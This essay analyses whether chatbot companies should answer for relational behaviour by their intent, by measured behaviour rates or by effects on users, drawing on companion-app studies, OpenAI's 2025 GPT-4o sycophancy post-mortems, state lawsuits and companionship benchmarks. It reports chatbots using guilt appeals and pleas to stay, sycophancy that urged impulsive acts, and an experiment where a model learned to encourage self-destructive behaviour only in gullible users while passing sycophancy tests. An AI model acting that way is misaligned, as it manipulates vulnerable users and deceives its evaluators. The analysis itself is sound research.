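# Judging chatbot relational behaviour by developer intent, measured behaviour or effects on users

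## What is being judged, and three ways to judge it

A chatbot shows relational behaviour when it treats the user as a friend, partner or confidant, for example by claiming to miss them or urging them to stay when they say goodbye. Companion apps like Replika are built to provide this, and sell conversation with a customisable character that remembers the user. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 337 such apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. General-purpose chatbots show relational behaviour too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI states that ChatGPT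 "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships" but accepts that people may use it that way.

Many users find comfort in conversations with chatbots. Some come to depend on them in ways that damage their lives, and families have sued companies over the deaths of young users. A company could be held responsible for what it intended the chatbot to do, what the chatbot measurably does, or what happens to the people who use it. Much of the difficulty arises because companies don't write a chatbot's replies line by line, so its behaviour can differ from what they intended.

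### Relational behaviour and emotional dependence

For their experiments, Kirk and colleagues split relational behaviour into human-like cues (humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience) and moves that build a relationship, such as disclosing more over time and signalling investment in the user. A single reply can contain both relational behaviour and its opposite. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent four models a message from a user who felt that only the chatbot truly understood them. Google's Gemma-3 replied that it doesn't experience things as humans do, but also that the message brightened its day. OpenAI's o3-mini offered to be there at any time and added that the user deserved care from the people around them. Anthropic's Claude was also warm, but spent much of its reply encouraging the user to look after human relationships.

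The term "relational behaviour" is therefore neutral. *CompanionSim* (2026), a framework for generating test conversations, lists 13 companionship behaviours. It classes both a reminder that the speaker is an AI and a deliberately invalidating reply as "anti-companionship" behaviours. Few people would want a chatbot that invalidates lonely users, so less relational behaviour is not automatically better. But some relational behaviour is clearly bad. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) heard from 16 young adults about AI partners that claimed to need their care, pushed the relationship along and begged for love. The study can establish that this happens but not how often, because the sample was small and the researchers approached some participants because they had posted about their experiences.

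Emotional dependence is a condition of the user in which reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's own judgement. This definition closely follows that of Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They call the condition overreliance and classify it separately from any harm that results. They identify it by the character of the reliance rather than its intensity, because using intensity would mean deciding how much emotional support from an AI is too much. They also say explicitly that affection, intimacy or attachment can be meaningful to a person without undermining well-being or autonomy.

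A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening, is fond of it, and still sees his daughter on Sundays is a frequent and attached user, but nothing described here makes him dependent. A student who opens the app for ten minutes a day, but no longer trusts her own view of a quarrel until the chatbot has confirmed it, is much closer to dependence. Judging by hours of use would wrongly rank the widower as the more dependent of the two. Consistent with this, *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that young adults' accounts of their own use do not match time-based measures of dependence. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) relays a similar caution from addiction research, that heavy engagement is not harmful unless it leads to distress or impairment.

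Researchers who classify conversations have had to write down such exclusions. Under the coding guide in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), gratitude and the disclosure of trauma or grief count as attachment only if the user also shows emotional dependence on the replies or uses the language of a relationship. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) examines whether the person finds their use hard to regulate and whether it interferes with the rest of their life.

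Published figures can blur the distinction. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users that Rauh and colleagues cite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers the same figure as evidence of emotional dependence, a much more severe condition that it defines as intense craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and thought patterns such as self-deception. Many attached users would not meet that definition. OpenAI warns that its estimate may change materially as its methods improve.

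### How relational behaviour gets into a chatbot

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of books, articles and forum posts. To continue a story about a jealous lover, it has to capture how jealous lovers talk. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call the characters learned this way personas, and argue that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They report that a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer. Claude models also express distress and joy, and the researchers know of nothing in the later training that would directly reward this. *Story Imprinting* (2026) adds experimental support. Its researchers trained models further on stories about human characters, with no direct information about the Assistant,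 and found that the characters' traits could still carry over to the Assistant.

Manipulative language can also come from training data. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that novels contain plenty of it and that filtering is hard because manipulation can be subtle. A chatbot may therefore produce a plea not to leave even though nobody at the company wrote it, rewarded it or thought about it.

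Marks and colleagues' account calls for caution because they are unsure how complete it is, and because it comes from Anthropic, which sells a chatbot and has some interest in the view that human-like behaviour arises by default. Anthropic's own summary, *The persona selection model*, does say that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically. Even if nobody chose a default behaviour, developers may be able to prevent it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found guilt appeals and similar tactics in 37% of the replies to goodbyes that they collected from popular companion apps, but none in Flourish, a well-being app.

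Next, the company shapes the Assistant in post-training. Developers first show the model examples of good replies. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, one or more reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The company picks the examples and the signals, but not all of their effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to be warmer and saw error rates on safety-critical tasks rise by 10 to 30 percentage points, while scores on standard benchmarks held up. The models also became more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) examines whether the cause is warmth itself, a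 persona that is warm unconditionally, or the wider disturbance of retraining. Whichever it is, the developer trained for warmth and also got errors it had not chosen.

Training on user ratings encourages relational behaviour more strongly, because people like it at first. Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week trial with five versions of one model, from cold to very warm. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. The gap was 4 points by the twentieth session, and participants never found the warm versions more helpful. A company that trains on ratings from short conversations will reward relational behaviour more than its users would after a month.

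*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how far this can go. The researchers took a small model with ordinary safety training, had simulated users give its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, retrained it on the results and repeated the cycle. In one setting, the users wanted to do something self-destructive and rewarded encouragement. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them. The researchers then made only 2% of the users reward such replies, and gave those users backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or overdependence. The model learned to encourage that 2% and behave properly with everyone else, and standard tests for sycophancy often showed no deterioration. The researchers never told the model to look for dependent people; they trained it only to win approval. Language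 models played the users, and the researchers concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but gives little evidence of how often commercial training does.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, to make its default personality more intuitive, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The model began validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended", although the company's published behaviour guidelines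 explicitly discouraged this.

The evidence for OpenAI's good intentions comes from OpenAI itself, though its account includes details that reflect badly on the company. Automated tests and a small user trial had gone well, but some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody intended the model to be sycophantic, but people did choose the reward signal and decided to release the model after hearing the testers' concerns.

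After training, the company can add standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation and the user normally never sees. The company's choices are easiest to see in these instructions. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that the website of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was exposing the instructions for its personas, including a romantic anime character called Ani. The prompt for another persona, a conspiracy theorist, included the words "Keep the human engaged". An unofficial copy of Ani's instructions, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, describes a codependent relationship and extreme jealousy, which fits the "possessive" girlfriend in MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*. If the copy is genuine, someone explicitly asked for that behaviour. Instructions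 can also be used to reduce unwanted behaviour, as when OpenAI changed the system prompt to make GPT-4o less sycophantic before fully withdrawing the update. On apps where users create and share characters, the person who asked for the behaviour may not work for the company.

The last layer is the product around the model. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats lasting memory of the individual user as critical for a companion and optional for a tool. Rauh and colleagues tested five companion apps and recorded many other features, such as voice calls, notifications, "relationship" levels that unlock intimacy, and in Replika a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Designers choose such features deliberately, but they don't always know what effect a feature will have with a particular model. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had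 no evidence that it does so broadly. When Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model with access to their earlier chats, the access made no difference to how likeable or engaging they found the model.

It is hard to tell from outside which layer produced a behaviour. Rauh and colleagues logged 171 instances in which an app presented its character as human-like. They traced 67 to the interface and 84 to the model's text, and could not separate the two in the other 20. When a tester said they were leaving, the character in the app Nomi asked them not to go and said it would miss them "deeply". That reply could have come from pre-training, from ratings or from an instruction, and its wording alone doesn't show which.

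### Three standards, and what tort law asks

Each standard picks a different fact for the company to answer for.

- **Developer intent:** a company answers for having built and released a chatbot while aiming at users' attachment or dependence, knowing that dependence would follow, or consciously disregarding the risk.
- **Measured behaviour:** a company answers when a given version of its chatbot, under stated conditions, shows a defined relational behaviour more often than a set limit allows.
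- **User outcome:** a company answers for the harmful changes that its chatbot causes in the lives or health of the people who use it.

Two doctrines in American injury law do not require proof of a bad motive. Strict liability makes a company responsible for harm from a defective product without proof that it was careless, though the injured person must still prove the defect and that it caused the injury. Negligence is responsibility for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, which a court judges by comparing what the company did with what a careful company would have done about a foreseeable risk. A maker that tested thoroughly and still missed a flaw might defeat a negligence claim but lose a strict liability one. Claimants often plead both, as a mother did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* after her 14-year-old son died by suicide.

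Neither doctrine matches any of the three standards exactly. Both require an injury, which is a user outcome. Negligence also depends on the company's conduct, including what it should have known, which covers more than what it intended. Strict liability also depends on whether the product was defective, and measurements of a chatbot's behaviour could be evidence of a defect.

### Four test cases

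The following cases are invented.

**Case A.** A company wants users to become attached and trains its model to make that happen, but the training hardly works. When a user says goodbye, the model simply says goodbye back, and nobody is harmed.

**Case B.** A company wants a helpful assistant and has no interest in making users attached to it. Training on user ratings produces a model that tells people it misses them and asks them to stay. Some users become dependent on it and are worse off as a result.

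**Case C.** A company works to prevent dependence, and its model shows little clinging behaviour in tests. One user still becomes dependent on it and is harmed.

**Case D.** A company designs its companion to cling, and it does. Most users report that they feel less lonely.

A first reading under each standard comes out like this:

| Case | Developer intent | Measured behaviour | User outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
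| A | Against the company | For the company | For the company |
| B | For the company | Against the company | Against the company |
| C | For the company | For the company | Against the company |
| D | Against the company | Against the company | For the company |

Intent and outcome give different verdicts in every case. Measured behaviour gives the same verdict as outcome in A and B, and the same verdict as intent in C and D. The cases are deliberately awkward. If a company designs a chatbot to act clingy, and it does so and harms its users, all three standards give the same verdict and the choice between them matters less.

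Several of these entries could change with more facts. Case B depends on whether anyone at the company noticed the clinging before release and went ahead anyway, as OpenAI did when its testers were uneasy. In Case C, something else may have caused the user's troubles. In Case A, the company aimed at attachment, which need not harm anyone, and it is not obvious that this counts as aiming at dependence. In Case D, a minority of users reported no relief, and even those who felt less lonely could still be dependent, so the users' reports don't establish how well they are doing.

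## Judging by what the developer intended

Under this standard, a company's responsibility depends on what the people in charge wanted, knew or chose to ignore. If two companies release chatbots that behave the same way and harm the same number of people, only one of them may be held responsible.

### Kinds of intent

American criminal law has a useful vocabulary for this. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Suppose that a chatbot begs users to stay and that some of them become dependent on it. The company could have been in any of four positions:

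- **Purpose:** it wanted dependence, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A manager wrote that users should feel unable to stop, because users who can't stop keep paying.
- **Knowledge:** nobody wanted dependence, but managers were practically certain that it would follow, because their own research had found it in an earlier version.
- **Conscious disregard (recklessness):** managers knew of a serious risk that they had no good reason to take, and took it. Staff had warned them, and they released the chatbot without looking into the warning.
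- **Mere foreseeability:** the danger never occurred to anyone at the company, although a careful company would have thought of it.

Developer intent covers purpose, knowledge and conscious disregard. Foreseeability alone falls under negligence, because a company can overlook a foreseeable danger and so have no attitude towards it.

ChatGPT has so many users that OpenAI can be practically certain somebody will come to depend on it, whatever the model is like. Carmakers are just as certain that people will die in their cars, and hardly anyone thinks they intend the deaths. For knowledge to indicate intent, the company has to know something more specific, for example that a particular feature makes dependence much more common and that it could remove the feature.

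### Training targets and unintended manipulation

A company may never write down that it wants dependent users, but it must choose what to train its model towards. If it rewards the model for thumbs-up ratings or time spent in the app, and the model gets that reward by making users dependent, it is unclear whether the company intended the dependence.

The company did intend to reward the chatbot for ratings or time spent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes a way to work out what else such a choice encourages. By the paper's definition, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions to the things they affect and on to the reward. If a path from a decision to the reward passes through some feature of the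 user, the system has an incentive to influence that feature. For example, when a chatbot is rewarded for time spent, its replies can make a user more attached, and an attached user stays longer, which increases the reward. A chatbot rewarded for ratings has a similar but probably weaker incentive, because a correct answer to a tax question also earns a thumbs-up.

Anyone at the company could draw that diagram before training starts, so choosing time spent as a target is decent evidence that the company should have foreseen dependence. The incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because the model may have too little data to learn the path or may learn an easier way to get reward. If an employee pointed out the path and managers went ahead, the choice is also evidence of conscious disregard. It shows purpose only if the company wanted the model to meet the target by making people dependent.

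The period over which a company adds up the reward matters too. A recommender system can't addict anyone in a single step, as the same paper points out, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could change a user gradually. This complicates a remedy for sycophancy that OpenAI announced after the April 2025 update, which was to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people tire of, but it could also reward a model for making users dependent on it, if dependent users say they are satisfied.

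*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists four things to consider when attributing intent to an AI system: the designers' aims, the aims of the product or service, the user's aims, and the system's foreseeable effects. It accepts that the last of these may have more to do with negligence than with intent. A companion app that relies on subscriptions has a commercial interest in users becoming attached, whatever its engineers feel about it. This makes the product's aims the most tempting of the four to rely on, but a commercial interest doesn't prove intent, just as profiting from members who never turn up doesn't prove that a particular gym wants them to stay at home.

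Researchers also use the word "intent" for something inside the model. Both *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) count a system as intending a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. In that sense, a model might intend to keep a user talking even if its developer would strongly object. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* stresses that describing a system this way does not absolve its designers. It also relays the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. By that test, a company that pushes for retention and doesn't care how the model delivers it is manipulating its users.

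### The argument for judging by intent

The case for this standard has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Blame requires a guilty mind.
2. Companies control their aims, but they can't fully control what a trained model does.
3. Punishing companies for mistakes made in good faith deters useful products.
4. A company should therefore answer for relational behaviour only if it aimed at attachment or dependence, knew that dependence would follow, or consciously disregarded the risk.

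The claim about blame fits common sense, since people are angrier with a friend who lied to them than with one who honestly passed on something false, even if the damage was the same. In a company, however, many people share each decision. One team adds a reward signal, another extends the model's memory, a third runs the tests, and a manager approves the release. Each of them knows a part, and perhaps nobody knows enough to have a guilty mind. A court could combine what they knew, but it would then be blaming the company for a state of mind that no person had. The premise also doesn't cover compensation, which a company can owe without deserving blame, as under strict liability.

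Judging companies only by their aims leaves nobody responsible for manipulation that emerges without a plan, as it did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The case for doing so is that companies control their aims, and it seems unfair to judge anyone on what they can't control. But companies have more control over unplanned behaviour than this implies, since they can test for it, retrain the model or hold back the release.

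Defenders of intent can reply that a definition of manipulation that omits it would include accidents, a problem that *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* acknowledges. A system trying out actions during training might do something covert and harmful only once, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation. But requiring the behaviour to be frequent would exclude the accident just as well, and outsiders could check frequency more easily than intent.

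A company that faced punishment for every honest mistake might make its chatbot cold, or stop offering it to lonely people. But it is hard to tell an honest mistake from a dishonest one when the company holds the training records, testers' notes and meeting minutes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* observes that outside researchers struggle to monitor recommender systems without the owner's permission, and that owners rarely give it when the findings could hurt their reputation.

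A standard that depends on knowledge also gives companies a reason not to study their products' effects. OpenAI counted the users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment and published the figure, which a claimant can now cite as proof of what OpenAI knew. A rival that never counted such users has created no such evidence against itself. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this problem in American courts. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact to be highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that cancels a study of dependence because it fears the results might meet that test, but one that simply never commissions a study would not.

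Defenders of the standard can answer much of this by looking at what a company does after being told about a problem. Once users, researchers or staff have reported that a chatbot makes people dependent, the company chooses how to respond, and it hardly matters that the behaviour was originally unplanned. Outsiders may have a copy of the warning, and the company can't avoid being warned by declining to do research. If managers read the warning and change nothing, a court can reasonably infer conscious disregard.

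That inference doesn't help people whom the chatbot harmed before the first warning. The warning also has to be specific and reach someone with the power to act. If the company responds with a partial fix, the dispute is then about whether it did enough.

### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI's two post-mortems on its sycophantic GPT-4o update are detailed enough to try out this kind of inference. In the first, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, published on 2 May 2025, it explained how a model trained partly on users' ratings passed review.

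OpenAI's pre-release review had four parts: automated tests, hands-on testing by expert staff, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. No test tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and researchers were working on emotional reliance, but none of this was part of the review yet. The expert testers who had doubts about the model did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about its changed tone and style.

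OpenAI then had to decide whether subjective impressions should delay a model that had tested well. It released the model because the users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

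Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI meant to make users dependent. It wanted people to like the model, and its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy. The account doesn't show knowledge either, since the automated tests had generally looked good. Conscious disregard is harder to rule out. Staff had discussed the risk, OpenAI added a reward that can favour agreeable answers, nobody tested for that effect, and managers overrode the testers' unease. But the testers hadn't named the problem, and OpenAI's remark that ratings can favour agreeable answers came after the event. It is unclear whether anyone who approved the release saw the connection at the time. Negligence seems the better description on the published account, because OpenAI knew of a general risk and had not built a test for it. The testers' notes and the records of the decision, which OpenAI holds, could change that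 assessment.

OpenAI's quick response after the release counts in its favour. But in its second post-mortem, OpenAI linked sycophancy to emotional over-reliance and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when only qualitative signals pointed to them. Having acknowledged this risk, OpenAI would find it much harder to claim good faith if it later released a model with the same fault and had not tested for it.

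The notice's implications for the restored version, which OpenAI described as more balanced, are less clear. GPT-4o remained in use until February 2026, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, and Florida connects it with many of the incidents in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

### The state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The claims below are unproven allegations.

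The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states present the sycophancy of some OpenAI models, and their imitation of human emotion, as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Arizona alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged use, including by minors, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. It also alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend".

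On its own, a chatbot's manner is weak evidence of its developer's purpose. A model can pick up emotional language in pre-training and sycophancy from user ratings, so we would expect both whether or not OpenAI wanted users to become dependent. Evidence of what managers knew would help the states more. They allege conscious disregard, saying that whistleblowers and internal watchdogs warned of dangers but OpenAI still rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing. The states also call the harms foreseeable, and Idaho calls OpenAI's behaviour reckless, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The claims about purpose, disregard and foreseeability would each need different proof.

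Other claimants have used OpenAI's first post-mortem against it. Florida, which sued in June, quotes the company's statement that GPT-4o had skewed towards overly supportive responses, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* calls sycophancy "a designed feature" of the model. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit, presents the same statement as an admission. OpenAI did admit that the model behaved this way, but it was describing a mistake in how it had used feedback, not a design goal. The Lines complaint also alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled the safety team and compressed months of safety testing into one week to get GPT-4o to market. This allegation bears more directly on intent and, if true, would be strong evidence of disregard, but it concerns the model's original launch in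 May 2024, almost a year before the sycophantic update.

The states suing OpenAI may not have to prove that it intended to build dependency. Most American law on deceptive trade practices does not require intent, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, although courts still treat proof of intent as key evidence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says the states' template is a New Mexico case in which a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. New Mexico argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they weren't. A state can prove that a company knew its statement was false without proving that anyone wanted children to become addicted.

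OpenAI answers that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", but concedes that no system can be perfect. It points to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, introduced in August 2026. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

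Break reminders are some evidence against an aim of maximising engagement. The usage figures help OpenAI's case less, because an average can hide a small group of heavy users and a person can be dependent on a chatbot they use for only ten minutes a day. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, also questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are children or teenagers, AsiaOne reports. Safeguards from August 2026 are weak evidence of what the company intended earlier, when all the incidents in the suits may have taken place.

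### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

A finding about intent doubled the damages in one social media case. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of K.G.M., a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation for negligence. It then found that the companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, which serve to punish and deter.

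Section 3294 of California's Civil Code defines malice as conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury, or as "despicable conduct" carried on with "a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". The claimant has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" that suffices for negligence. Foreseeable harm is not enough on its own, but the jurors could have found malice without thinking that Meta or YouTube had set out to harm children.

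Section 3294 also specifies whose state of mind counts. A corporation owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent acted with malice, or authorised or ratified someone else's malicious conduct. Unease among product testers wouldn't be enough unless someone at that level knew of it. Findings about state of mind will therefore sometimes depend on how executives come across when they testify. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that the jurors did not find Meta's chief executive credible. K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, said this was because he had put a well-prepared witness off his guard.

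After the verdict, both companies asked the judge to order a new trial or override the jury (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge refused on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and the companies appealed in July (Talk 650 KSTE, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). If an appeal court threw out only the malice finding, K.G.M. would keep her compensation but lose the other half of the award.

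Malice may be harder to prove against a chatbot company than against a social media company. Designers of a social media platform decide to build each feature, so someone had a reason for it and may have written it down. A chatbot may beg a user to stay without anyone having decided that it should, and the claimant then has to show that someone senior learned of the behaviour and let it continue.

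### The four cases

In Case A, the company trains its chatbot to make users attached to it, but the training fails. Judged by intent, the company is still at fault, because the training failed only by luck. However, wanting users to be fond of a chatbot is much less serious than wanting them to be unable to stop using it. There is no injured user to compensate, so the verdict would matter mainly to a regulator.

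The verdict in Case B favours the company as long as nobody there knew about the clinging, but it can change once someone finds out. If testers reported the model's pleas to stay and managers released it anyway, the company may have consciously disregarded the risk from the start. If the first reports came from users after the release, the company is responsible only for harm that happened after it read them and left the model unchanged. People harmed before that get nothing under this standard, though they might still win a negligence claim if a careful company would have tested for clinging.

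Case C is the easiest to decide, and the verdict is for the company. With enough users, the company may be practically certain that someone will become dependent, but it worked to prevent that rather than disregarding the risk.

In Case D the verdict goes against the company, because it chose the clinging. Even if it only wanted to relieve loneliness, clinging was its chosen means, and people intend their means as well as their ends. The relief that most users report doesn't change what the company intended, but it could affect a finding of malice, since a company that sincerely believed clinging was good for lonely people, and had no warning otherwise, has not consciously disregarded anyone's safety. If managers knew that the clinging was harming a minority of users and kept it for the subscription revenue, a California jury could find malice in a suit by one of those users.

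## Judging by how the model behaves

Judging by measured behaviour gives two companies the same verdict when their chatbots beg users to stay equally often, even if one company planned the begging and the other never noticed it.

### Behaviour as a rate

A model can answer the same message differently each time, so the claim "this chatbot begs users to stay" is incomplete without a rate and the conditions under which it holds. A complete claim would be that this version of the chatbot, under these instructions, begs this kind of user to stay in, for example, 12 of every 100 conversations in which they say goodbye. The rate can change if any of those conditions changes.

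Two tests from 2026 gave opposite results for xAI's Grok, but they tested different versions. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) gave the worst scores of eight models to two versions of Grok available in April. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave the best score of 26 models to Grok-4.7, which xAI released in September. The tests differ, but *EUDAIMONIA* also found that Grok-3 had been the worst of its models 19 months earlier, so much of the difference is probably due to real change in Grok. Grok-4.7's good score is still a poor guide to how it would behave as Ani, the jealous girlfriend, because a character comes with its own instructions.

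Models also behave differently with different kinds of users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in matched conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. Overall, the models behaved slightly better with the teenagers. But they were 20 percentage points less likely with teenagers than with adults to give emotional support without encouraging dependence (for example, by professing affection). An average over all users and behaviours would not show this difference.

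Finally, the failure rate depends on whether it is calculated per check or per message. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of Huang and colleagues' checks, but it failed at least one check on 32.2% of messages, because most messages carried several.

A single transcript can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but not how often the behaviour occurs. In one 36-turn trial, Singh and colleagues saw a version of Grok call the simulated user "my beloved" and pledge its "unwavering devotion". This is a good reason to test the model further, but it could happen in half of such conversations or in one in a thousand. Published transcripts are a poor guide to the rate because people naturally publish the ones that shocked them.

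A low rate can still affect many people. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and tells the user to drop their friends in one of every 100,000, that is 1,000 conversations a day, yet a tester who ran 1,000 conversations would probably never see it. A small app that does the same in 5% of its 10,000 daily conversations does it 500 times a day, half as often as the large chatbot, but puts each of its users at far greater risk. A regulator that cares about both the risk to each user and the total number of cases would need stricter limits for the biggest products.

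### Tests of companionship behaviour

Kaffee and colleagues built INTIMA from users' accounts. They searched a ChatGPT forum for posts containing the word "companion", picked 53 detailed ones, and listed 31 things that users did or described, such as naming the chatbot, grieving, or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 messages covering all 31. Each tested model answers every message once, and another language model rates each reply for eight traits.

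Four of the traits reinforce companionship: sycophancy, human-like expression, keeping the user talking longer than they need, and presenting AI as better than people. The other four maintain boundaries: directing the user to other people, declining to replace a professional, mentioning that the chatbot is software, and refusing a human role.

All the models reinforced companionship more than they kept boundaries, although they rarely presented AI as better than people. The researchers' *AI-Companionship Leaderboard* gives these scores, where a higher number means more reinforcement:

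| Model | Average | Assistant traits | Relationship and intimacy | Emotional investment | User vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 95.2 | 97.9 | 91.4 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| o4-mini | 80.8 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.5 | 89.5 | 84.9 | 61.7 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 75.9 | 78.3 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 91.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.6 | 88.1 | 84.9 | 71.7 | 53.6 |
| Phi-4 | 59.5 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 48.3 | 35.7 |

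Claude and o3-mini have almost the same average score but behave very differently. Claude was the most reserved of the six models when users treated it as a friend or lover, but one of the least reserved when they were lonely, grieving or struggling. When a user mentioned anxiety and depression, Claude told them their feelings were valid, while Phi-4 suggested a mental health professional. Kaffee and colleagues worry that models generally keep fewer boundaries with more vulnerable users. But a struggling person may need comfort more than a boundary, and the scores can't show whether they do.

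These models are now old, and INTIMA tests only single messages, so it can't measure behaviour that develops later in a conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the 14 human-like behaviours it covers first appeared after several turns. The paper's study of 1,101 people confirmed that its measurements predict how human-like users find a model.

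Singh and colleagues tested how far models go along with a user who keeps trying to deepen the relationship. A language model played four characters, including Ray, a recently widowed retiree. In some conversations, the character chatted normally. In others, the character increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, expressed attachment to it, handed decisions over to it, or did all three. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns and had a judge model score every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the relationship).

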